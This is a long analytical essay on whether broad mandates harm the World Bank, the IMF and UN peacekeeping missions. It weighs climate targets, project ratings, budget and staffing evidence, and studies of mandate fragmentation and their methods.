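The Breakthrough Institute's main example of waste is Guinea-Bissau, a very poor West African country of about two million people. It complains that money went toward cutting emissions by 30 percent in a country that emits only 0.1 tons of carbon per person. *Let Them Eat Solar Panels (And Efficiency)* (Bryce, 2025) had already called the Bank's plan for the country "Exhibit A" in a parade of obscenities. The institute also uses the phrase "ridiculous decarbonization", but Moss's *Ridiculous decarbonization* is about São Tomé and Príncipe.

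The plan itself, the World Bank's *Guinea-Bissau* (2024), answers much of this. The 30 percent cut is the government's own pledge under the Paris climate agreement. The Bank's staff concluded that "the best adaptation is high socioeconomic development". Of the urgent measures they priced, the only one aimed solely at cutting emissions would cost about $5 million, while those aimed solely at adaptation, such as irrigation, a sturdier power grid and a social safety net, would cost about $95 million. Only about a third of the population has electricity, and staff recommended hydropower from neighboring countries and more solar power as part of a least-cost plan.

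The figure of 0.1 tons also appears to leave out deforestation. The Bank estimates that forest loss has released 74.8 million tons of carbon dioxide since 2001, which works out to more than 1.5 tons per person each year.

The critics still have a reasonable concern about attention. The Bank created this series of country climate reports under its climate plan, so a large team of specialists spent time on climate policy in a country that has had 17 coups or attempted coups since 1973. They could have studied its schools or courts. A government that depends on foreign money also has good reason to promise whatever donors like to fund. But the institute doesn't name a project that the Bank dropped to make room for climate work, so the example doesn't establish that the Bank diverted resources from other work.

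### The American charge of mission creep

In April 2025 Scott Bessent, Yellen's successor at the US Treasury, told the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, that the Bank and the IMF had lasting value but that mission creep had led both into sprawling agendas. He wanted the Bank to return to growth and poverty reduction, finance gas and nuclear power as readily as renewables, and stop lending to countries such as China that could manage without its loans.

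Some of this repeated what independent critics had been writing for years. CSIS had also called for the Bank to lift its ban on nuclear projects and stop lending to China. But the US government had its own interests. The United States is the largest exporter of liquefied natural gas and China's main rival, and the Trump administration opposed climate finance generally. Gabbatiss notes that the administration's plans for the Bank included lending for new gas drilling, which the Bank had stopped funding in 2019. So the Treasury was asking for more kinds of lending while complaining that the Bank's mission was too broad, less than three years after it had pushed for the wider mission. Bessent could still be right about focus, but his speech is weak evidence about how well the Bank works.

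The Bank conceded some points. In June 2025 its board lifted the ban on nuclear power, and Banga continued to put jobs first, although he defended the climate target at that autumn's annual meetings. Management also began a large reorganization. Researchers at the Center for Global Development, relying partly on rumors about the changes, call it damaging and cite an internal survey in which only 40 percent of staff saw a culture of openness and trust. Still, people who fear for their jobs spend time protecting themselves, and advocates of a narrower Bank should take that lost time into account. The IMF faced the same American complaint but avoided such an upheaval.

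In April 2026 Bessent again criticized the climate target as "distortionary" and welcomed the coming expiry of the climate action plan behind it. But 19 of the Bank's 25 directors had signed a statement in 2025 saying they wanted both a plan and a target. The United States, Russia, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia refused to sign, and Japan and India abstained. In May 2026, directors representing nearly 100 developing countries asked the Bank to extend the plan for another year. Bessent had described climate action as an elite belief, but in a poll by the think tank ODI, 79 percent of developing-country officials wanted development banks to invest in solar power and only 13 percent wanted gas plants.

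On 29 June 2026 the World Bank (2026) announced a compromise that dropped both the 45 percent and the 35 percent targets but extended the plan. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group will assess how the plan has worked. The Bank will still report its climate finance and will also track net greenhouse gas emissions and the number of people with better protection from climate risks. IDA keeps its own 45 percent target until 2028.

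This decision lets researchers test whether the target had an effect. If the climate share falls at IBRD, which has lost its target, but not at IDA, which still has one, that would suggest the target was changing what staff financed, or at least what they counted as climate finance. If both shares stay near their present level, borrowers probably wanted most of these projects anyway. American pressure could also lower the share at IBRD, so researchers would need to examine which projects changed as well as the totals.

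### Evidence from project ratings

When a project ends, its manager writes a report on the results, and the Independent Evaluation Group reviews it and rates the outcome on a six-point scale from highly unsatisfactory to highly satisfactory. About a quarter of projects also get a more detailed review with a field visit. Bulman, Kolkma and Kraay (2015), in *Good Countries or Good Projects?*, warn that evaluators judge each project against its own objective, so a team can earn a better rating by aiming lower. Goldemberg, Jordan and Kenyon found that a project's fit with its country predicts its contribution to development better than donors' own ratings do.

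By this imperfect measure, the Bank's performance did not collapse as its agenda grew. *New evidence on why some development projects fail* (Otor and Pryke, 2014) reports that 17 percent of Bank projects failed to reach satisfactory outcomes between 2009 and 2011. More recently, according to the Center for Global Development, 86 percent of IDA projects were satisfactory. These figures cover different groups of projects, so they can't establish a trend. Donors also rate the Bank highly when they compare many organizations.

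IFC does much worse, with only 46 percent of its projects in the countries that IDA serves rated satisfactory. IFC has a narrower function than IDA, which works with governments in almost every sector, so narrowness alone doesn't guarantee success. But private investment in very poor countries is risky, and that may explain most of the gap.

The average time to prepare a project fell from 19 months to 12 under Banga, when the Bank's mission was at its widest. Einhorn had blamed heavy requirements for the high cost of borrowing, and the shorter preparation time suggests that managers can remove some of the delay without giving up any sector. It is not yet clear whether the faster projects will turn out as well.

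*Good countries or good projects?* (Denizer, Kaufmann and Kraay, 2013), the largest study of the ratings, analyzed more than 6,000 Bank projects evaluated between 1983 and 2011. Differences between countries accounted for only about 20 percent of the variation in ratings, and the other 80 percent was among projects within the same country. Bulman and colleagues later put the country share at 10 to 25 percent, using 3,821 World Bank projects and 1,342 from the Asian Development Bank.

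Denizer and colleagues also found that projects with funding spread across more sectors had better outcomes, the opposite of what critics of breadth would expect. They found weak evidence that larger and more complex projects fail more often, and new projects did about as well as repeats of earlier ones.

These correlations may not be causal. For example, projects on which the Bank spent more for preparation and supervision did worse, probably because managers spend more on projects that are difficult to begin with. Similarly, managers may attempt projects in several sectors only where they trust the local officials. All the measured factors together explained just 13 to 16 percent of the variation in outcomes.

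On balance, including something difficult seems to harm a project more than including several different things. In *Volume, Risk, Complexity*, Eilers, Kluve and colleagues (2023) studied 1,124 projects of Germany's state development bank, KfW, which had picked them for evaluation at random and had them rated by people who hadn't worked on them. Technically complex and longer projects got lower ratings, but the number of institutions involved made no difference. Gelb, Tata and colleagues, however, recommended fewer activities per project after reviewing 20 World Bank projects for special economic zones and industrial clusters, several of which had unsatisfactory ratings. Their sample is small, and all of its projects were of an ambitious type.

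None of these studies isolates the effect of the Bank's overall breadth, and those that compare projects within one bank could hardly do so. If a broad mandate distracted senior managers and made every project worse by the same small amount, comparing the projects with one another would not reveal the damage.

Bulman and colleagues compared projects at the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank. Health and public administration made up 35 percent of the World Bank's projects in their sample but only 6 percent of the Asian Development Bank's, which concentrated on agriculture, transport, energy and water. Evaluators at the two banks may apply different standards, so the ratings can't show which bank does better work. The researchers could still compare the factors associated with success at each bank, and these were much the same. At both, a project manager's record on other projects was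 a strong predictor of success. To find out whether the narrower bank gets better results, a single team of evaluators would have to rate similar projects from both, such as rural roads in the same country.

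## The International Monetary Fund: new policy areas on a flat budget

For twenty years the IMF took on new policy areas while its budget hardly grew. If broad mandates do harm by overstretching staff, the harm should be easier to see at the IMF than at the World Bank, where lending grew along with the agenda.

The IMF lends to governments that are running short of foreign currency, trains and advises officials, and examines the economic policies of all 191 members, in most cases every year. In these examinations, which it calls surveillance, a small team visits the country, writes a report and gives advice, which a government that isn't borrowing is free to ignore. Most of the new subjects entered the IMF's work through these reports.

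### Wider work under an unchanged treaty

The IMF at first oversaw a system of fixed exchange rates, in which the United States tied the dollar to gold and other members tied their currencies to the dollar. After that system collapsed in the 1970s, members amended the IMF's treaty. The 1978 amendment let each country choose its own exchange rate arrangement and extended IMF surveillance to other policies. *The Evolving Application of the IMF's Mandate* (2024), a study by the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, explains that the legal mandate has not changed since then. The IMF's work has grown through decisions of the Executive Board, where about two dozen directors represent the member states.

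Banking was one of the early additions. Before the 1990s, staff did not regularly check whether a country's banks were sound. Crises in Sweden, Mexico and East Asia exposed this gap, and in 1999 the IMF began assessing financial systems jointly with the World Bank. In 2007 the Board put financial policy on the same footing as exchange rates, monetary policy and government budgets. The extra work did not guarantee success, since the Evaluation Office describes the global financial crisis that followed as unforeseen. But hardly anyone now thinks the IMF should ignore banks, as it would have had to under a rule that kept staff to their original subjects.

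In 2012 the Board adopted the Integrated Surveillance Decision, which still governs what staff cover. They must always examine the four core policies, and they should examine any other policy that can "significantly influence present or prospective balance of payments or domestic stability" (the balance of payments is the record of a country's transactions with the rest of the world). IMF staff call such a policy "macrocritical". Like the World Bank's rule that lending must rest on economic factors, this test excludes very little, because corruption in a tax office, an aging workforce or repeated hurricanes can all eventually destabilize an economy.

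The directors could not agree on a list of macrocritical subjects in 2012, so the list grew one subject at a time. Between 2018 and 2022 the Board approved separate strategies for governance, social spending, digital money, climate change and gender. All five subjects had first appeared in the Managing Director's Global Policy Agenda, a twice-yearly statement of priorities. The evaluators suspect that this schedule encouraged new topics, because a Managing Director would not want to repeat the last statement.

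The Board held 28 formal and informal meetings on the five strategies, but most directors thought that the Managing Director and a few large shareholders had made the main choices. Some directors, but not others, had private meetings where they saw drafts and suggested changes. The IMF's expansion therefore looks much like UNDP's move into climate adaptation, in that the head of the organization proposed it and the member states approved it. However, groups of governments such as the G7 and G20 were also asking for new work.

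### Scope, traction and resources

The 2024 evaluation covers surveillance from 2012 to 2023. The evaluators read internal and public documents, searched 1,192 country reports by computer, and interviewed directors, officials, staff and outside experts. They also surveyed staff, 441 of whom (17.8 percent) replied. Staff unhappy about their workload may have been more likely to reply, or they may have been too busy to do so. The evaluators did not judge the quality of the IMF's work in each new area.

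They describe the IMF's difficulty as a trilemma between scope (the range of subjects it covers), traction (the influence of its advice) and resources. Traction depends on good analysis and on members' believing that all are treated equally. An organization that widens its scope on fixed resources will lose traction unless it drops some work, finds savings or relies on outside experts.

The IMF's resources changed little. In 2024 dollars, it spent $1,389 million of its own money in fiscal year 2003 and $1,376 million in 2023. Staff numbers rose 8.6 percent, from 2,902 to 3,152, though the count has included long-term contractors since 2010. Donors pay for some of the training and technical advice, so the IMF's total activity grew more than these figures show. Two rounds of streamlining freed about 4 percent of the budget a year for new priorities, and staff worked overtime to cover part of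 the rest. The IMF aims to keep overtime for professional staff at or below 10 percent. All five regional departments exceeded that target in every year from 2012 to 2023, and the strategy department averaged 17 percent.

### Four filters that let most subjects through

The IMF has rules for deciding which subjects a country team should cover. The evaluators count four of these rules, which they call filters, although the IMF never specified the fourth.

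| What staff must decide | Filter | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to cover a subject | Is it macrocritical? | How to tell, and how many years ahead to look |
| Whether to give advice | Does the IMF have the expertise? | What counts as expertise, and what to do when the experts are busy |
| How deeply to cover it | How relevant, severe and urgent is it? | What these words mean, and how to rank subjects by them |
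| How often to cover it | None specified | How staff should choose the years |

Guidance from 2015 combined the first two filters into four cases. When a subject was macrocritical and the IMF had experts in it, staff had to analyze it and give advice. When it was macrocritical but the IMF lacked experts, staff were to analyze it with outside help. When it was not macrocritical but the IMF had experts, staff could cover it if the government asked. When it was not macrocritical and the IMF lacked experts, staff could not cover it. The governance and climate strategies then weakened the expertise filter by implying that staff should advise on any macrocritical problem, even if the IMF had no expertise in it.

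Whether an issue counts as macrocritical also depends on the time horizon. Over thirty years, a country's schools and birth rate may affect its stability more than this year's budget does. In the survey, 63 percent of respondents thought staff should judge whether something is macrocritical over one to five years. But in 2021 the Board added "economic sustainability" as a priority, and 74 percent thought this called for looking more than five years ahead.

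Climate policy shows how far staff could stretch the rules. In a 2021 background paper for the Board, staff conceded that cutting emissions is not mainly a domestic problem, since no country can stop climate change alone. They therefore justified the work under a different part of the 2012 decision, which covers policies whose spillovers disturb the international monetary system. Several directors objected that some climate policies weren't economic or financial policies. The resulting guidance "strongly encouraged" coverage for the 20 largest emitters but left it voluntary.

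The evaluators acknowledge that vague filters let a team concentrate on corruption in one country and pensions in another without asking the Board to rewrite the rules. The drawback is inconsistency. Almost a third of the staff who replied did not think their colleagues shared an understanding of "macrocritical", and nearly half did not think the IMF applied the test evenhandedly across the five new areas. Staff also reported that reviewers in other departments pressed them to include particular subjects in every report, which led teams to cover a standard list instead of choosing subjects for each country.

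### Strategies first, money later

The Board approved and published strategies before it decided how much to spend on them. The climate strategy of July 2021 called for 95 posts paid for from the IMF's own budget and 20 paid for by donors. Management had asked for a 9.1 percent budget increase to cover several areas of work, but that December the Board agreed to 6 percent. Climate work got $27 million instead of $36 million, digital money $14 million instead of $20 million, and inclusion and gender $2 million instead of $7 million.

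Citrin and Rollins (2026), in *The IMF's Climate Change Work*, report that the IMF scaled back its published climate plan. Staff would analyze climate issues in about 45 country reports a year instead of 60, and climate risk in two-thirds of financial system assessments instead of all. They would review the most vulnerable countries' climate policies every four years instead of every three. Then in 2022 the IMF took on work the plan had not included when it created the Resilience and Sustainability Trust, which makes long-term loans to help countries prepare for climate change and pandemics. Staff expected the trust to cost $15 million a year to run, partly covered by a fee on the trust.

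In these cases the IMF announced plans before funding them, a mistake that even an organization with two tasks could make. A broad mandate makes the mistake more tempting, because directors can please each group of members by approving the strategy it favors and postpone choosing among those strategies.

The Board also lacked the information to make that choice. The IMF's time-recording system tracked products, such as country reports, but not policy areas, so the budget office estimated spending by policy area from staff surveys held twice a year. It estimated that the new areas took 11 percent of spending in fiscal year 2020 and 6.2 percent in 2022. Most of this decline, which coincided with the IMF's adoption of strategies for these areas, came from corrections for double counting and from changed definitions. Recorded spending on climate rose from $16 million to $28 million over the same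 two years.

The evaluators concluded from their interviews and survey that staff spent more time on new subjects than the budget figures indicated, sometimes at the expense of core work. They are probably right, but the data needed to say how much more are missing. Without those data, neither critics nor defenders of the new work can show whether gender analysis displaced work on exchange rates.

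By 2024 the IMF had not dropped any of the newer areas or ruled that any had stopped being macrocritical, and staff had begun work on artificial intelligence and industrial policy. The directors added priorities easily but found it very hard to agree on what to end, because the members they represent want different things.

### The case for the wider scope

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found the IMF's wider scope consistent with its legal framework and with members' needs, and did not conclude that the IMF had exceeded its mandate. Members broadly agreed that both the core and the newer subjects were relevant in a decade of frequent economic shocks.

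This is good evidence that the new work was legitimate, but weaker evidence that it was worth the resources it used. Members agreed that each subject mattered, but not on which mattered most. As long as the budget stayed flat and staff absorbed the work, a government could support a new subject without giving up anything visible.

Kristalina Georgieva, the Managing Director, accepted much of the evaluation and supported clearer guidance for staff and better budget data. She resisted a separate strategy for the whole institution and preferred to settle priorities in the next Comprehensive Surveillance Review, which periodically examines how the IMF monitors economies. An earlier attempt at such a strategy, in 2004–06, had already recorded a feeling that the IMF was being pulled in too many directions, but it took a lot of staff time and faded after the Managing Director at the time left. Georgieva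 also pointed out that the directors had knowingly given climate work less money than staff wanted. Most directors still saw merit in an institution-wide strategy, and she offered a compromise in which the Board would weigh trade-offs during the review.

The evaluators proposed a "spectrum" of engagement. At one end, the IMF would only signal that a subject matters for the economy, perhaps in a speech or an occasional paper, and leave the details to other organizations. At the other end, its own experts would analyze the subject in depth every year, as they do with the core policies. In between, teams would cover different subjects in different years.

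The spectrum is attractive because the Board never has to remove a subject from the list, which it has been unable to do. It also fits the theoretical result that leaders with scarce attention should manage a few tasks closely and put the others on a fixed schedule. But someone still has to decide where each subject belongs, and the members who want gender or climate work will push for those subjects to be placed toward the expensive end. Relying on other organizations also takes effort. The IMF's arrangements in the newer areas, such as with UN Women on gender, were mostly informal. The evaluators wanted a general statement of principles for such partnerships, but Georgieva doubted it would be "of much practical use".

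### Did the older work suffer?

In 2024, heads of IMF country teams told evaluators that the longer list of subjects was hurting the quality of surveillance, because small teams had to write about fields they barely knew. Several directors also worried that it was hurting core advice. The evaluators concluded that coverage had become uneven in both old and new subjects, and that this reduced the traction of the IMF's advice.

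These witnesses are well informed, but the evaluators did not compare the quality of core advice before and after the IMF took on the new subjects. They documented strain, which is weaker evidence than a measured fall in quality. Some of the strain came too early for the five strategies to have caused it. IMF staff estimated that excess overtime in fiscal years 2008 to 2013 equaled the work of 60 full-time people, and the first strategy dates from 2018. Overtime then declined somewhat but stayed above the target. Among senior staff it averaged more than 20 percent from 2020 on, when the IMF was making 128 pandemic-related commitments worth $160 billion. Crises and a flat budget would have strained the staff of an organization with a narrower mandate too.

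The office examined the question again in *The IMF and Climate Change* (2026), which covers January 2021 to June 2025. It found overspending in the early years and some shifting of resources in the departments that worked most on the new climate loans, but "no significant crowding out overall" and no meaningful effect on the quality of the IMF's operations. Citrin and Rollins, whose background paper uses budget and personnel data, interviews and surveys, judged that the risk of crowding out had been moderate.

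The two evaluations conflict less than they seem to. Climate work received the largest share of the 2021 budget increase, enough for an estimated 70 new posts, while most of the earlier expansion received no new money. This difference fits the prediction that a new task does less harm when an organization hires people for it. The climate result therefore doesn't show that the whole agenda was harmless. Social spending, for instance, was not among the five areas that the 2021 increase funded by name, although part of it overlaps with inclusion, which was.

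Much of the poor work that the climate evaluators found was in the new field itself. Some of the reforms the IMF attached to its climate loans fell far outside its expertise, which made them harder for governments to carry out and for the IMF to monitor. The reforms were also shallower than the IMF had expected. Technical advice on climate went much better, because staff built it into their existing help with budgets and public investment and left other matters to partner organizations. This is one of the clearest examples at the IMF of the difference between adding a related task and adding a dissimilar one.

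Critics of mandate breadth can also cite an evaluation of the IMF's fiscal advice, released in December 2025. Advice on taxes, spending and debt is clearly core work for the IMF. Bretton Woods Project's *IEO's fiscal policy evaluation highlights serious flaws in IMF surveillance* (2026) argues that the findings confirm what civil society groups had long said about the shortcomings of this advice. The group campaigns for changes in IMF policy, so it had reason to stress the criticisms.

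Even if every criticism is correct, faults in core work need not come from a broad mandate. Economists can misjudge a budget because their models are poor, because a government withholds data, or because they are reluctant to offend it. Some faults may even come from too little attention to newer subjects. The climate evaluators found that country reports often called public money tight without spelling out the trade-off between long-term spending needs and sustainable debt, a finding they say echoes the office's 2025 work. Many reports did not estimate the cost of a government's climate goals. Dropping climate from the Fund's work would not make those fiscal projections more realistic. To blame breadth, one would need to show that fiscal advice got worse in the countries where teams had taken on the most new subjects, after allowing for how troubled those countries already were.

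### What the IMF cut and kept in 2025 and 2026

After Bessent's speech in April 2025, Georgieva promised to take the American concerns into account. According to Zawya's *IMF will incorporate US concerns in its policies, Georgieva says*, she explained that the IMF is a membership organization and does what its members want. She added that it had no climate experts as such. Bretton Woods Project's *Future of IMF's climate work uncertain as climate crisis intensifies* (2025) calls that remark "surreal", given how quickly climate work had grown since 2019. The remark was an understatement, but the 2021 budget plan had intended two-thirds of the new climate posts for general macroeconomists who could also do other work.

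That September, news reports described a reorganization of the IMF's strategy department. The IMF planned to merge its climate division and its inclusion and gender unit into a new division for "macro-financial and structural policies", according to Devex's *An America First vision for the World Bank and IMF*, which cites Bloomberg. The IMF had not publicly confirmed the plan at the time. Pressure came from both the Trump administration and the Biden administration, which had also expressed doubts about the IMF's focus on climate, according to The Spokesman-Review.

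The share of IMF country reports with substantial climate coverage jumped to almost 80 percent by 2022, then fell below 50 percent in 2025. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office attributes the drop to lower interest among some governments, weaker signals from the IMF's leadership and a streamlining exercise by management. Staff also told the evaluators that internal pressure had raised the earlier figure, mostly by adding passing mentions of climate. If so, readers lost very little from part of the decline.

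Because the filters for taking up a subject were vague, staff could drop climate as easily as they had adopted it, without the Board having to declare that it was no longer macrocritical. The narrowing therefore followed a change in the wishes of the largest shareholder rather than a new ranking of economic risks, which the 2024 evaluators had asked for. The National (2026) reports that by April 2026 Bessent thought both the IMF and the World Bank were moving in the direction the United States wanted.

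Most national authorities told the climate evaluators that the IMF should keep at least its recent level of climate work, but members holding about a third of its quotas (the capital shares that largely determine votes) wanted less. When the Board discussed the evaluation in 2026, "a few Directors" asked whether climate work had crowded out the core mandate, but the Board as a whole signaled broad support for it, according to Bretton Woods Project's *New Independent Evaluation Office report calls for stronger integration of climate* (2026). The IMF kept the Resilience and Sustainability Trust, and staff projected that pledged money could meet demand until late 2030.

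The evaluators now see a danger of cutting too much. They argue that advice on budgets and banks has to take account of climate damage, so losing climate specialists could weaken core work as well. Georgieva, in the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Statement by the Managing Director on the IEO Evaluation* (2026), broadly supported their recommendations but left the future of the work to several reviews then under way. The main one was the Comprehensive Surveillance Review, due before the October 2026 annual meetings in Bangkok according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *New from BWC* (2026). The IMF was using that review to apply the 2024 evaluators' framework for choosing among subjects. The Board had endorsed the framework two years earlier, but staff had begun making cuts a year later without using it.

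## UN peacekeeping: missions with long task lists

At the IMF, evaluators found that staff were overworked but could not determine whether the older work had suffered. UN peacekeeping missions are better documented. The Security Council sets out each mission's tasks in a resolution, and the Secretary-General reports several times a year on what the mission is doing. Researchers can compare the resolutions with the reports to see which tasks a mission carried out and which it neglected.

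### From two tasks to 209

The first UN peacekeepers were unarmed military observers sent to Palestine in 1948 to supervise a truce. The force that went to Cyprus in 1964 had two main tasks, preventing new fighting and helping to restore law and order, and its mandate took up one paragraph. *Decorating the "Christmas Tree"* (Oksamytna and Lundgren 2021) notes that the mandate of the mission that began in the Central African Republic in 2014 runs to fourteen pages. That mission has to protect civilians, coordinate help with elections, support the extension of state authority, monitor human rights, help reform the security forces, and support mediation.

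Most of the growth came after the Cold War. According to Eugene Chen's *A New Vision for Peace Operations* (2024), the UN set up more missions between 1990 and 1994 than in the previous forty years. The mission that helped Namibia to independence was the model for the broader missions. Marrack Goulding, who later headed the UN's peacekeeping department, thought it arguably the most successful of them all because it finished early and under budget. Failures in Somalia, Rwanda and Yugoslavia then made governments more cautious for a few years, but the Security Council resumed writing broad mandates in 1999.

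Di Salvatore, Lundgren and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing the Peacekeeping Mandates (PEMA) Dataset*, coded 365 resolutions on 27 African missions. The five oldest missions, from the early 1990s, started with an average of 5.8 tasks, while five missions from the 2010s started with an average of 20.8. Some of this growth comes from finer wording, because the Security Council now lists police reform and military reform separately instead of writing "security sector reform". But much of the work was new, such as promoting reconciliation or economic development, which most of the later missions had to do and none of the early ones did.

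Mandates also grow after a mission arrives. The mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) began in 1999 as a small liaison operation that helped observe a ceasefire. The Security Council added disarmament in 2000, support for elections from 2003, and offensive operations in 2004. It only started to shorten the list of tasks in 2016.

In March 2018 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked the Security Council to stop writing mandates that looked like Christmas trees, with tasks added for everyone who had a cause to promote. "Christmas is over," he said, according to the United Nations report of the speech, and UNMISS, the mission in South Sudan, "cannot possibly implement 209 mandated tasks". He argued that the UN was weakening its impact by attempting too much.

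Whether UNMISS had 209 tasks depends on what counts as a task. Di Salvatore and colleagues sort the contents of a mandate into 41 kinds of task, and two other datasets use 11 and 50, so none of them could produce a figure of 209. In *When Do UN Peacekeeping Operations Implement Their Mandates?*, Blair, Di Salvatore and Smidt found 10 tasks in the same mission's mandate for 2015. The mandate did not grow twentyfold in the three years or so between the two counts. Guterres presumably counted each separate instruction as a task. Patrolling a camp and warning villagers of an attack would then be two tasks, while the researchers would record both as one, protecting civilians.

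A mission's task list can therefore get much longer without adding any new kind of work. The larger figure is still useful to the mission's managers, who have to assign and report on every instruction, but it is a poor measure of mandate breadth.

### Who adds the tasks

Before the Council creates a mission, it usually asks the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, to assess the country and recommend a mandate. France, Britain or the United States then normally drafts the resolution, and governments negotiate it. Oksamytna and Lundgren compared the recommendations with the resolutions for 19 missions that began between 1998 and 2014.

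The Secretariat recommended 238 tasks in all. The Council accepted 212, dropped 26 and added 24 of its own, so the missions began with 236 tasks, two fewer than the Secretariat had proposed. These figures don't fit the view that ambitious officials push reluctant states into new work, or the view that states overload a cautious staff.

The Council and the Secretariat wanted different things. The Council dropped 12 percent of the peacebuilding tasks, such as reforming courts, but only 6 percent of conventional peacekeeping tasks. It rejected support for early economic recovery four of the nine times the Secretariat proposed it. The tasks it added included protecting civilians and women, which can require peacekeepers to use force. Seven of the 24 tasks it added had never appeared in an earlier mandate. The United States, which pays about 28 percent of peacekeeping costs, dropped more tasks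 and added fewer than France, which pays less than 6 percent.

Even when the two lists match, it is unclear who first wanted a task, because officials try to anticipate what the Council will accept and governments can lobby them before the report comes out. The comparison also covers only initial mandates, so it excludes later growth like that in the DRC.

Chen explains why both the Council and UN headquarters keep adding tasks. The Council's ten elected members serve for only two years, and many champion a few issues and try to get them into as many resolutions as possible. At headquarters, specialist units gain influence and money when their subject appears in a mandate. The mission bears most of the burden of each added task, so nobody negotiating the mandate has a strong reason to refuse it.

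### An index of fragmentation

Blair and colleagues asked whether missions struggle when their tasks are dissimilar. They sorted the tasks into three categories. Security tasks include disarming fighters, protecting civilians and enforcing ceasefires. Peacebuilding tasks include running elections and reforming the police, courts and prisons. Cross-cutting tasks are promoting human rights, protecting children, preventing sexual violence, and considering gender in all the mission's work.

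Their index of mandate fragmentation is 1 − (*s*² + *p*² + *c*²), where *s*, *p* and *c* are the shares of the mandate's tasks in the three categories. It equals the chance that two tasks drawn at random, with replacement, come from different categories. If a third of the tasks fall in each category, the index is 1 − 3 × (1/3)², or 0.67, the highest possible score. If 80 percent fall in one category and 10 percent in each of the others, it is 1 − (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or 0.34. A mandate with only security tasks scores zero.

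A long mandate can be less fragmented than a short one. In 2015, UNMISS had ten tasks, split evenly between security and peacebuilding, which gives a fragmentation score of 0.5. The mission in Liberia had 17 tasks that year, but 13 were peacebuilding, so its score was between 0.36 and 0.39, depending on how the other four were divided. Adding another peacebuilding task would have lowered the score slightly.

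The index's accuracy depends on its categories. Prison reform, voter education, public health and landmine clearance all count as peacebuilding, so a mission with only these four tasks would score zero, even though they require different kinds of experts.

The index also doesn't measure whether two tasks conflict. In Cambodia in the early 1990s, the UN had to disarm the factions and hold an election. The prospect of losing the election made some factions unwilling to give up their weapons, and the mission suspended disarmament about six months before the vote. In South Sudan, the Council told peacekeepers to help extend the state's authority and to protect civilians from abuses by that state. A mission with these two tasks gets the same score as one whose security and peacebuilding tasks support each other.

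### What missions left undone

Blair and colleagues studied 12 African missions between 1998 and 2016, all with broad mandates and authority to use force. They measured process performance, the share of mandated tasks that a mission carried out or helped with in a given month. They measured effort as well as results because people on the ground judge peacekeepers by both. Civilians died in attacks near Beni in the DRC and at a base in South Sudan, but local reactions to the peacekeepers differed. Near Beni, peacekeepers reportedly hid in their camps during mass killings, and crowds demanded that they do their job or leave. In South Sudan, peacekeepers tried to repel the attackers, and the people sheltering at the base praised them.

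The researchers took the tasks from the mandate dataset and the activities from a second dataset, which they built from 465 of the Secretary-General's progress reports. They could match 35 kinds of task across the two datasets. If a report mentioned an activity anywhere in the country, they counted it as carried out in every month the report covered.

They expected fragmented mandates to reduce performance because of the delegation and coordination problems that theorists describe in other organizations. To test this, they used fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time and remove changes that affected all missions at once. They also adjusted for the number of tasks, the mission's size and age, the length of the conflict, and the host country's population, income and type of government.

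When mandates were more fragmented, missions carried out a smaller share of their peacebuilding tasks. The estimate for security tasks was also negative, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Removing the first year of each mission, when staff are still arriving, made little difference. Violence had a similar effect on peacebuilding, and there was some evidence that fragmentation did more harm where there was more violence.

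The difference between the two kinds of task fits a breakdown in cooperation between soldiers and civilians better than it fits an overloaded mission, which should have hurt security work as well. Soldiers can do most security work without much help, but an election adviser or prison expert in a dangerous area needs soldiers for transport and protection. The difference also fits a deliberate choice by commanders to put security work first when they can't do everything.

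Because the study adjusts for the number of tasks, it measures how mixed a mandate is and only indirectly how long it is. It therefore supports Guterres less than it seems to. Cutting 50 instructions from a mandate would not reduce fragmentation if the same mix of security, peacebuilding and cross-cutting work remained.

The measure of performance is also generous, because one workshop for prison guards counts as much as a national program to rebuild the prisons. A mission with a scattered mandate could score well by doing a little of everything, so the study may miss cases where such a mandate makes the work shallower.

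On the other hand, the measure may treat sensible choices as failures. *Is Christmas Really Over?* (2019), a study by the independent organization Security Council Report, found some ranking of tasks in eight of the 17 mandates that the Council regularly renewed, although Blair and colleagues write that the Council seldom says which tasks matter most. The mandate for Mali required the mission to carry out secondary tasks only if they did not impede the main ones. A mission that set aside secondary tasks in a bad year to follow this instruction would receive a lower score.

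### Does the mandate cause the poor performance?

Fixed effects remove lasting differences between countries, such as colonial history, but not changes within a country that affect both the mandate and the mission's work. For example, if a peaceful country returned to war, the Council might add security tasks to a mandate that was mostly peacebuilding, which would raise the index. The war would also stop civilian staff from traveling, so they would do less peacebuilding. Peacebuilding would therefore fall as the index rose, even if the new mandate had no effect on it.

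Blair and colleagues think this problem is limited because the Council often copies text from one mandate to another and is slow to react to events. After civil war broke out in South Sudan in December 2013, the Council took six months to refocus the mission on security. But six months is a short delay in a study that covers 18 years. Two of the three researchers also helped build the mandate dataset, and their article on it emphasizes how much mandates vary and how the DRC mission's mandate changed with the course of the war.

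They also used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects a mission's performance only by changing its fragmentation. Their instrument was the average fragmentation of all other African missions in the same year. They reasoned that the Council will keep a mandate simpler when its other missions are already complicated. Conditions in Liberia should not influence the mandates for Mali or Burundi, so any change in Liberia's mandate that comes from those mandates should be unrelated to local events. The results were similar to the earlier ones. More fragmentation was associated with less peacebuilding, and the estimate for security tasks was slightly positive but not statistically significant.

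This works only if complicated mandates elsewhere do not affect a mission directly. The researchers point out that each mission has its own budget and that UN rules did not let one borrow from another. By 2024 the UN had begun to let missions borrow cash from each other, which weakens this argument for later years. Missions also compete for staff, and Blair and colleagues note that the UN struggles to find enough legal experts and civil affairs officers. If missions elsewhere hire the few available judges, a mission may do less court reform whatever its own mandate requires.

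That flaw would make fragmentation look less harmful than it is. A mission tends to have a simpler mandate in the years when other missions have complicated ones, and in those years it would also be short of experts. The shortage would hide some of the benefit of the simpler mandate.

A more serious problem is that the instrument, the average score of the other missions in the same year, depends arithmetically on each mission's own score. Suppose three missions have scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 in the same year. The averages of the other two are then 0.55, 0.45 and 0.40. The most fragmented mission always has the lowest average among the others, whatever the Council intended. To the extent that the analysis compares missions within the same year, the instrument is largely each mission's own score reversed, so it carries the same local influences it was supposed to remove. A strong correlation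 between the instrument and the score therefore does not show that the instrument is valid, and the instrumental-variable result may add very little to the fixed-effects result.

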